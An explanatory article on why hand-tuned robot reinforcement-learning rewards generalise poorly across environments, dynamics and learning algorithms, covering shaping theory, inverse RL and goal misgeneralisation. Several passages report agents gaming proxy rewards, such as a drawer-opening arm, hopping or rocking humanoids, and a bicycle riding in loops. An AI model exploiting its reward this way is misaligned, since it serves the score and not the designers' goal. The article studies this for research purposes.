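# Why robot rewards designed apart from policy training generalise poorly, and how the two can be joined

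## How a robot's reward is written and then optimised

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score over time. Roboticists use it for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking over rough ground or opening a drawer. Usually an engineer writes the reward function first, and a separate process then trains the robot to maximise it. Such a reward can work well in the simulator where the engineer tuned it but fail when the ground, the robot's load or the training algorithm changes. Several lines of research try to fix this by using the robot's behaviour during training to adjust the reward.

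### A four-legged robot that must walk at a set speed

An operator might command a Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog with twelve motorised joints, to walk forward at 1 metre per second. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2025) trained this robot in simulation with a fairly standard set-up. Many times a second, the robot takes in its state, which consists of its joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity relative to its body, how fast its body is moving and turning, the commanded velocity, and its previous action. An action is a list of twelve target angles, one per joint, and a simple controller drives each motor towards its target. The policy, the rule that turns a state into an action, is a small neural network with three layers of 128 units.

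At every step the reward function returns a number. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of these numbers with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Affonso and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred time steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. For a policy that acts fifty times a second, a hundred time steps is two seconds. A clumsy step that makes the robot stumble a second later therefore still lowers the policy's total discounted reward.

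The training algorithm here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for legged robots. It runs the current policy, estimates which actions led to higher returns than expected, makes those actions more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The learner is the algorithm and all its settings (discount factor, learning rate, training budget).

### The reward as a weighted sum

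Most hand-written robot rewards add up several components, each with its own weight:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Affonso and colleagues use nine components for the Go1. Four of them show the pattern.

| Component | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−‖v − v_command‖²) | 1.5 |
| Vertical body motion | v_z² | −2.0 |
| Joint torque | sum of squared torques | −0.0002 |
| Action rate | squared change in action since the last step | −0.01 |

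Suppose the robot moves at 0.8 metres per second instead of 1, its body bobs at 0.1 metres per second, every joint applies 5 newton-metres, and every target angle has changed by 0.1 radians since the last step. Speed tracking then contributes 1.44, vertical motion −0.02, torque −0.06 and action rate about −0.001, for a total of about 1.36. A robot that stands still gets 0.55 from speed tracking. Walking therefore earns more reward than standing still under these weights, but it would not under every set of weights, and good weights are hard to find by hand. For ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, the same team cut the tracking weight to 1.0 and the torque penalty to an eighth.

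*CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts a walking trial as a success if the robot covers 10 metres within 15 seconds without falling. A designer could reward this directly, giving 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. But an untrained robot falls every time, so every attempt scores 0 and the reward doesn't distinguish slightly better attempts from worse ones. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives this sparseness as the reason designers substitute a denser reward. The success rate is then the true objective, and the weighted sum that stands in for it is a proxy reward.

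### Write, train, look, adjust, freeze, deploy

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes the full process from writing a reward to getting a physical Go1 robot to walk. The reward has five positive terms and fourteen penalties. The researchers train the policy in Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim, which runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once on one graphics card, and a full run takes about three hours. They then check how the robot moves and revise the reward. In earlier attempts the policy pushed joints to their limits for single time steps, so they gave that behaviour a weight of −100. The robot also scraped its calves along the ground when walking backwards, which they stopped by penalising thigh and calf contact. The final policy ran on the physical robot with no further training. It walked on gravel, sand and slopes, and stayed on its feet through three kicks of increasing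 force.

The 4,096 simulated robots differed from one another. Foot friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.1, the mass of the robot's parts from 0.8 to 1.3 times the nominal value, and a random push hit the body every 10 to 15 seconds. This is domain randomisation: training in many simulated variants with different physical settings, in the hope that the real robot, whose exact friction and mass nobody knows, will resemble something in the training set. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as maximising an average,

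J(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(π; r, ωᵢ)

where π is the policy, ωᵢ stands for the physical settings of the i-th variant, and G is the expected return there. The same r appears in every term. Randomisation varies the world and leaves the reward alone.

Randomising the dynamics does not make up for a poor simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, cites work on a quadruped where randomisation fell short until the engineers improved their model of the motors. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had the same problem, and trained a small network to imitate the Go1's motors.

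Reward design and policy training are separate here in that nothing the policy does during a training run changes the reward function. The scores vary from step to step because they depend on states and actions, but the reward is frozen, meaning that its formula and weights stay fixed. The engineer learns from watching the policy only between runs.

Reward design stays separate from policy training if feedback from the policy changes only something other than the reward. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, make the simulated terrain harder as speed tracking improves, but leave the reward alone. The method in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) is harder to classify because it changes the reward during training. It trains the policy on the task terms alone and later adds terms for matters such as energy use. If the switch comes at a step count that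 the designer chose beforehand, the policy's behaviour doesn't affect it and the separation holds. If the switch comes when the policy reaches some score, there is a little feedback, because the policy's performance determines when the new terms are added, though not what they are.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, write that roboticists treat the reward as "set in stone" when in practice they keep revising it. A designer chooses reward weights that work in some set of environments. Eventually the designer finds an environment where maximising that reward produces bad behaviour, adds it to the set and chooses new weights. This can continue after the robot is in use, but between revisions the robot optimises the current reward as if it were the true objective.

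### The reward design problem

The gap between what the learner maximises and what the designer cares about has a standard formal statement, which goes back to work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto in 2009. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, gives it as

R* ∈ arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A_M(R))]

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration and M is the environment. The learner A_M takes a reward R and returns a policy trained in that environment. F scores that policy on the true objective, for instance by the share of trials in which the robot covers its 10 metres. The expectation E averages over the randomness in training, since two runs on the same reward with different random starting parameters end in different policies. R* is the reward whose policies score best on average.

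This definition does not require R* to resemble F. A reward is good if training on it yields a good policy, so the 1-or-0 success signal may be a bad reward even though it describes the goal perfectly. *STRIDE* (2025) applies the same formulation to humanoid robots, and there the designer can query F only by supplying a policy. Judging each candidate reward therefore requires a training run, which is the main burden on any attempt to solve the problem by search.

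*MLREF* (2026) lists the environment, the set of rewards, the learner and the score F as separate parts of the problem. This separation is useful because R* depends on all four. A designer who tunes weights by hand is looking for a rough solution to the same problem, and that solution is also specific to one environment and one learner.

### Four changes that can break the result

A robot may meet states or objects that its reward wasn't designed for. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the library of reward terms that goes with Isaac Sim, contains a penalty on the squared difference between the robot's body height and a target height. An earlier version of the code, called ORBIT, measured height from a fixed zero level, which assumes flat terrain, according to a comment beside the function. If the target is 0.35 metres and the robot stands correctly on a platform 0.25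 metres high, its body is 0.60 metres above the zero level, and it can eliminate the penalty only by squatting until its body is 0.10 metres above the platform. The current version can add the terrain height measured by a sensor to the target.

A payload, a slippery floor or a worn motor may change the dynamics, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome. Usaratniwart and colleagues model this as a family of environments that share states, actions and reward but differ in their transition probabilities, and note that a policy trained on a few of these environments typically overfits to them. New dynamics can also change the balance between the reward's terms. In the worked example, the torque penalty was 0.06 per step. If a heavy load triples every torque, the penalty rises ninefold to 0.54 because torque is squared, which is more than a third of the speed-tracking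 reward even with the weights unchanged.

The same reward may also produce worse results when someone trains a different learner on it, even though the environment and the formula haven't changed. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

Finally, the policy's behaviour changes during training, and it may come to act in ways the designer never saw while tuning the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two scripted policies that score about as well as the high-scoring trained ones on the walking reward in HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem arising during training. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer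 of several, using a frozen reward model, a neural network that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the arm opened a different drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's record of task completion instead, success also rose but wrong-drawer failures barely changed, so the reward model had caused the increase in those failures.

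### A wrong reward and a failing policy

A failure in new conditions can come from the reward or from the policy, and each needs a different fix. On the platform, the reward is wrong because it gives correct posture a bad score, so further training there would only make the robot better at squatting.

Yang and colleagues found a clear case of the opposite. They trained four policies for a small quadruped on flat ground, all with the same reward and the same range of randomisation, which added at most 3 kilograms. They then tripled the body mass from 5.6 to 16.8 kilograms and tested the policies in simulation on five kinds of terrain. The plain policy never completed the 10 metres. A policy with one extra input, an estimate of how far the joints' motion differs from a simple model's prediction, succeeded in 64.5% of trials. On the physical robot, the plain policy fell in all three landings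 from a 0.2-metre platform, while the policy with the extra input never fell. Three landings is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the simulation.

The reward was the same throughout, and it still reflected the failures. Over all the test conditions in simulation, the plain policy earned less reward per step than the better one. Scoring the behaviour in the new conditions with both the reward and the true objective can therefore show whether the policy or the reward is at fault. The policy is at fault if both scores are low, and the reward is at fault if they disagree, as with the wrong drawer or the platform.

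A policy trained with a correct reward can also fail without losing any skill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward for this behaviour would correctly have been zero. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as the overloaded quadruped's, in which the policy can no longer do anything useful.

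Learned rewards can fail less predictably than a height formula. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a reward model may give arbitrary or misleading values in states outside its training data. Whether such errors do harm depends on when the robot uses the reward. A trained policy like the Go1's runs without the reward, so wrong values on platforms matter only if the robot trains on platforms. He and Dragan's simulated cars choose each trajectory by maximising the reward as they drive, so a wrong value in a new situation leads directly to a wrong action.

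## What a reward leaves undetermined outside its training environments

A designer who tunes reward weights by hand stops when the trained robot behaves well. This tests the reward only in the training environments, and many different rewards would pass the same test. These rewards can call for different behaviour in other environments, and more success in the training environments doesn't show which one the designer meant.

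### Two rewards that agree in every training building

Suppose a delivery robot drives through buildings, and its reward scores each route as a weighted sum of three features: progress towards the destination, distance driven on grey floor, and distance driven on a marked walkway. If φ(A) is the list of feature values for route A and w is the list of weights, the score is w · φ(A), and the gap between two routes is

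R(A) − R(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B))

Adding a vector v to the weights changes this gap by v · (φ(A) − φ(B)). If v is orthogonal to every feature difference between training routes, the change is zero for every pair of them, so the new weights rank the training routes exactly as the old ones did.

In the training buildings, the walkway is always grey and no other floor is, so the last two features, grey floor and walkway, are equal on every route. The difference between any two routes' features therefore has the form (a, b, b), which is orthogonal to v = (0, −1, 1). Adding v to the weights (1, 1, 0), which reward grey floor, gives (1, 0, 1), which reward the walkway. A training route with features (4, 2, 2) scores 6 under both sets of weights.

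The robot then moves to a building with a yellow walkway and grey floor everywhere else. Route A crosses the grey floor and route B follows the walkway.

| Weights | Route A: (5, 3, 0) | Route B: (5, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 8 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 8 |

If forklifts use the unmarked floor, the weights (1, 1, 0) send the robot in among them.

Such rewards can disagree by any amount. Adding ten times v gives the weights (1, −9, 10), which still rank every training route correctly but score route A at −22 and route B at 35. More training in similar buildings wouldn't help, because each new pair of routes gives another difference of the form (a, b, b). A single training building with bare grey floor would distinguish between the candidates, though the designer would still have to judge which route was better there.

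*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general condition for when this ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be what the designer can observe about a reward R, and g(R) what the designer wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. In the example, the two sets of weights give the same ranking of routes in the training buildings (f) but different best routes in the new one (g). If the new building also had grey walkways, they would give the same best route, and the designer would not need to know which set was right. With many kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, several rewards can remain possible even if the amount of data is infinite.

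### Broken correlations and missing features

In the walkway example, a good set of weights exists, but the training buildings were not enough to identify it because grey floor and walkway were correlated in them. That correlation did not hold after training. The remedy is a training environment where the two do not always occur together.

A missing feature needs a different remedy, which is to add it to the reward. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped one corridor in the new building, and the reward has no feature for wet floor. A dry route and a wet one may both have features (5, 0, 3), so they score equally under any weights. The designer has to add a fourth feature, but the old training buildings still can't determine its weight, because it was zero on every route there. Work on inverse reward design uses a similar case, in which lava appears only after the designer has written the reward.

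Some real failures combine a broken correlation with a missing feature. The early ORBIT height penalty relied on a correlation that failed on terrain with platforms, and no weight on the penalty could fix this without adding terrain height as a feature.

The scenes that look most difficult are not always the best at exposing a bad reward. In simulated driving, He and Dragan compared two ways of choosing the next road scene to show a designer. One was to pick scenes with other vehicles and obstacles close by, which look difficult. The other was to look for scenes that would best narrow down the rewards still consistent with the designer's earlier choices, and this exposed worse failures. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

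Information from outside the training data can also settle the ambiguity. If someone demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, a robot may learn to avoid laptops, even though the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. *GIFT* uses a language model to infer the person's intent from the demonstrations and then match each new object to a training object with the same role. The learned reward stays fixed and scores the new object as if it were the old one. On simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar objects, *GIFT* was more accurate than matching objects by appearance or by name at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer. The improvement over the next best method was about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. These tasks do test the reward under changed conditions, but the method depends on the language model correctly inferring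 what the person wanted.

### Shaping terms that keep the best policy the same

The robot's actions had the same effects in every building, and only the surroundings changed. A change in dynamics raises a separate problem, which is easiest to see in reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to make learning easier.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example of shaping that goes wrong. A bicycle has to move right along a short chain of states. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move back left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning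 agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't punish it for cycling away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, the added reward is

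F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, the potential could rise by 3 with each state to the right. A move right then gains 3 and a move back loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, just as it did before shaping.

The proof uses Q*(s, a), the highest expected return the robot can get after taking action a in state s. If R is the original reward, Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

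Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q* − Φ gives the highest returns available under the shaped reward. Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so the best action doesn't change. The same calculation works for any fixed policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

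The proof does not depend on the probabilities of the next states, so it holds equally for a dry floor, an icy one or a robot with a heavy load, as long as F uses the state that the robot actually reaches. The γ in F must also match the learner's discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the designer should set the potential of final states to zero. Otherwise the robot can gain by ending the episode in a state with high potential. The theorem covers only which policies are best, so a badly chosen potential can still slow training down.

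Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based shaping term may make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Without discounting, differences in potential cancel around any closed loop. The bicycle's bonus of 3 doesn't cancel, so the bicycle gains reward by riding in a loop. Whether it can do so depends on the dynamics, and the same bonus would be harmless on a track where the bicycle couldn't turn back.

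Most components of a hand-written robot reward are not potential differences. Designers add torque and action-rate penalties to the Go1's reward to change how it walks, so the theorem gives no guarantee when a heavier load upsets the balance between such terms.

### Learned rewards with the old dynamics built in

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, in the hope that the reward will still describe the task when the environment changes. But potential-based shaping never changes the best behaviour, so demonstrations can't reveal whether the inferred reward contains some. This would do no harm if the shaping always used the actual next state. Many learned rewards, however, take only the current state and action as inputs. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward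 can have the form

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a led to in training. If the same action now leads somewhere else, the formula still contains the old destination.

In a constructed example, a robot at a junction turns left or right, spends one step in the room it reaches, and stops. In training, left leads to a charging dock worth 1 and right leads to an empty room worth 0. The potential is 3 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting. Shaping adds 3 when the robot enters the dock and subtracts 3 when it leaves, so the step spent in the dock scores 1 − 3 = −2. Someone then moves the dock to the room on the right, leaving the left room empty.

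| Situation | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Rearranged, shaping uses the actual next state | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Rearranged, shaping uses the old next state | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The reward in the last row was perfect in training, and now it sends the robot to the empty room.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues address this by learning a reward that depends only on the state. They prove that this reward equals the true one up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under any dynamics, if three conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state. The learned reward must reproduce the expert's policy in the training environment. The training dynamics must link all the states together, in the sense defined in the proof.

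The argument is simplest when each action has one definite outcome. Fu and colleagues assume an expert who chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their value, so that the demonstrations show how much better one action is than another. A learned reward r′ that reproduces this behaviour can then differ from the true reward r only by shaping:

r′(s) = r(s) + γf(s′) − f(s)

for some function f. Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so f(s′) can't depend on it either. All the states that the robot can reach in one step from s must therefore have the same value of f. Call two states linked if the robot can reach both in one step from some common state. If chains of such links connect all the states, f is the same everywhere and the shaping is only a constant.

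The linking condition can fail in simple environments. A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step always lands on a square of the other colour. Squares of the same colour are linked to each other, but no link joins the two colours. The learned reward could then contain an unwanted bonus for one colour, which would matter if the robot could later stand still. Letting the robot stay in place during training removes the problem.

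Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains the reward and the policy in alternation. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to make its behaviour look like the expert's. The classifier contains a term that depends only on the state, g(s), and a separate term, γh(s′) − h(s), meant to absorb any shaping. After training, g alone serves as the reward in new environments.

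Fu and colleagues tested this in simulation under changed dynamics. They trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 when trained directly on the true reward. A policy from a standard imitation method, transferred without retraining, scored −59 and didn't move forward. In a maze whose walls had moved, only the state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

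Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the dynamics don't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version that could also use actions. The restriction also rules out terms found in many robot rewards, such as torque penalties, which depend on the robot's actions as well as its state.

Training leaves even more undetermined when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a step usually lands firmly but slips 10% of the time, and someone adds 1 to the reward for a firm landing and −9 for a slip. The average addition is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so no policy's expected return changes in training. On a wet floor where half of all steps slip, the average addition becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and scaling the two numbers together can make it any value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement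 Learning* (2024) proves more generally that two rewards can be indistinguishable in training and differ by any amount wherever an action's outcome probabilities have changed.

Demonstrations under several different dynamics can narrow the possibilities. With complete knowledge of two experts' policies, one can sometimes recover their shared reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions. In practice there are only finitely many demonstrations, and the recovered reward can be badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, one of which the experts prefer. Actions have no effect on where the expert ends up in one training environment and only a slight effect in the other, so the exact negative of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost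 perfectly. A policy trained on this reversed reward performs badly in a third environment, where actions matter more. They also prove that two experts are enough for the reward to transfer if their dynamics differ sufficiently, and that one expert is enough for small changes in dynamics under further conditions.

If a variable changes regardless of what the robot does, as daylight does, then no number of experts can fully identify the reward, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An unknown bonus for daylight adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it affects which policy is best only if the robot gains some control over the light. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features can remove this ambiguity, but the reward will still omit any feature that was not chosen.

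### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is right everywhere. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is their video-game agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was rewarded for collecting.

To find out what the agent had learned instead, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so its policy was to keep moving right, not to reach the wall. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each state. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall and were about the same whether or not the coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though they were trained together on the same correct reward.

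Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this kind of failure. The training environments must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and some simpler goal must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Even when both conditions hold, the failure may not occur, because it also depends on which goal is easier for the agent to learn.

Varying the goal's location in training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result, then spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and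 colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent was first trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about the reward there, and learned to pursue the coin. All of these experiments used video games, so they show that the failure is possible and sometimes easy to fix, but not how often it happens in robots.

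Rewriting the reward formula can't fix goal misgeneralisation by itself. The learner receives rewards only for the states the agent visits, so a new formula that returns the same rewards in those states gives it nothing new to learn from, even if the formula is better elsewhere. For example, in every training level, a bonus for getting closer to the coin would have been the same as a bonus for getting closer to the end wall.

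The reward formula matters once the designer also changes the training levels. If the coins are placed at random, an agent trained on the original reward learns to collect them, while an agent rewarded for reaching the end would still run right. A correct reward is also useful after training, because a designer who notices the coin agent's low score in the new levels can train it further on the same reward.

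## Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

A designer who tests a reward in only a few environments usually also tests it with only one learning algorithm. Through trial and error, the designer keeps the reward that produces good behaviour with that algorithm, which fits the reward to the algorithm as well as to the task.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, half of them most recently for a robotics task. Of the 24, 22 had refined their reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged it by watching the agent after training, and only two by scoring example trajectories. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still describes trial and error as the approach of most practitioners.

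### How a good weight comes to depend on the learner

In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross a road junction. The car's reward was −0.01 for each step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, estimated the undiscounted return for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds (20 steps) | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
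| Crashes halfway (10 steps) | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit (100 steps) | −1 |

Suppose a half-trained policy crashes in 30% of its attempts. Driving then earns 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 10.1 = −2.47 on average, which is worse than waiting, so the car may learn to stay where it is. A designer who sees this might cut the collision penalty to 2. Driving now earns −0.07, and the car keeps practising. But with the lower penalty, even a policy that crashes 60% of the time earns more by driving than by waiting.

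A learner that started from a safer policy, perhaps one copied from human drivers, could have used the penalty of 10 from the start. Knox and colleagues note that the collision penalty would generally have to rise as the driving improves, and suggest starting it low and raising it to its true value. With a fixed reward, the designer has to choose a single penalty, and which one works well in training depends partly on how bad the early policies are.

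### The same rewards under different learners

Booth and colleagues measured how closely rewards are fitted to a particular learner. They call a reward overfit to a learner if another reward does worse with that learner but better on average across a wider range of learners and environments.

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid that has walls, food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

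A reward here is a list of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] is the true objective. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, the closely related A2C, and DDQN, which is a neural-network version of Q-learning. These take longer to train, so that comparison covered only 107 rewards.

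For each learner, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective over all of training. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
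| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two learners agree on which of two rewards is better 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

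Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how good a reward is, and errors in the estimates push tau towards zero. But the largest differences remained when the researchers repeated the experiments. Across 1,000 new runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and for about 13,000 with 0.99. Across 30 new runs, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] kept it fed for about 139,000 of a million steps with DDQN, and for about 15,000 with A2C.

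The scoring also penalises rewards that make the agent learn slowly, even if the final policy is excellent. For a robot that stops learning before deployment, only the final policy matters. The correlations might have been higher if the researchers had scored only final policies.

Some rewards carried over better than others. The best one for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In the 1,000-run tests, it did at least as well as the rewards that had come first with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5. It equals 0.55 times the true objective, [0, 0, 1, 1], minus 0.05 per step, so the two rank policies identically over a fixed 200 steps. But at the higher learning rate it gave about 54,000 fed steps, compared with 77,000 for the best reward there. The true objective was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C, but its score was very different with DDQN.

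### Evidence from simulated robots

The same dependence appears in tasks larger than a grid with four reward values. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft, varying one reward weight and one learner setting at a time over a grid of 100 values each. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the learner's settings. The best weight for speed changed less, and the one for tilting hardly changed at all.

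They then used a search program to tune the learner's settings, the reward weights or both. On a simulated humanoid trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, the median score was 5,284 after tuning only the weights, 4,881 after tuning only the learner and 6,033 after tuning both. For a simulated arm wiping a table, the scores were 108, 132 and 136, in the same order. On the simpler four-legged "ant", tuning both was no better than tuning the learner alone. All these scores come from the task used for tuning, so they show that weights and learner settings depend on each other, but not that joint tuning helps when conditions change.

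*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) compared two learning algorithms on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A reward that engineers had tuned for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO. With FastTD3, a faster algorithm that reuses stored experience, the same reward made the robot jerk its arms so abruptly that the policy was unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this for FastTD3, but PPO then trained slowly on the new reward and produced a walk that was too slow to be useful. This is a single example, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

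A simpler reward may be less sensitive to the choice of learning algorithm. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) replaced the twenty or more terms common in humanoid rewards with fewer than ten. They report that these terms work on two humanoids and with PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC (a fast version of SAC). However, their training curves show speed tracking, and a policy can track speed well with an unusable gait. They also increase the penalties as the robot learns to stay up for longer, so the weights partly adjust to each learner's progress.

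### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The 30 participants had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward and an algorithm with its settings, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

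On average they tried 4.1 different rewards. All but one added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true objective directly.

To measure overfitting, the researchers retrained every reward that a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a participant's submitted reward as overfit if one the participant had rejected beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had submitted an overfit reward. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

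That measure also counts participants who simply picked a bad reward, because the researchers didn't check whether the chosen reward was better with the participant's own learning algorithm. Under a stricter measure, which averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfit. The study shows that designers often discard rewards that would work better with other algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about why.

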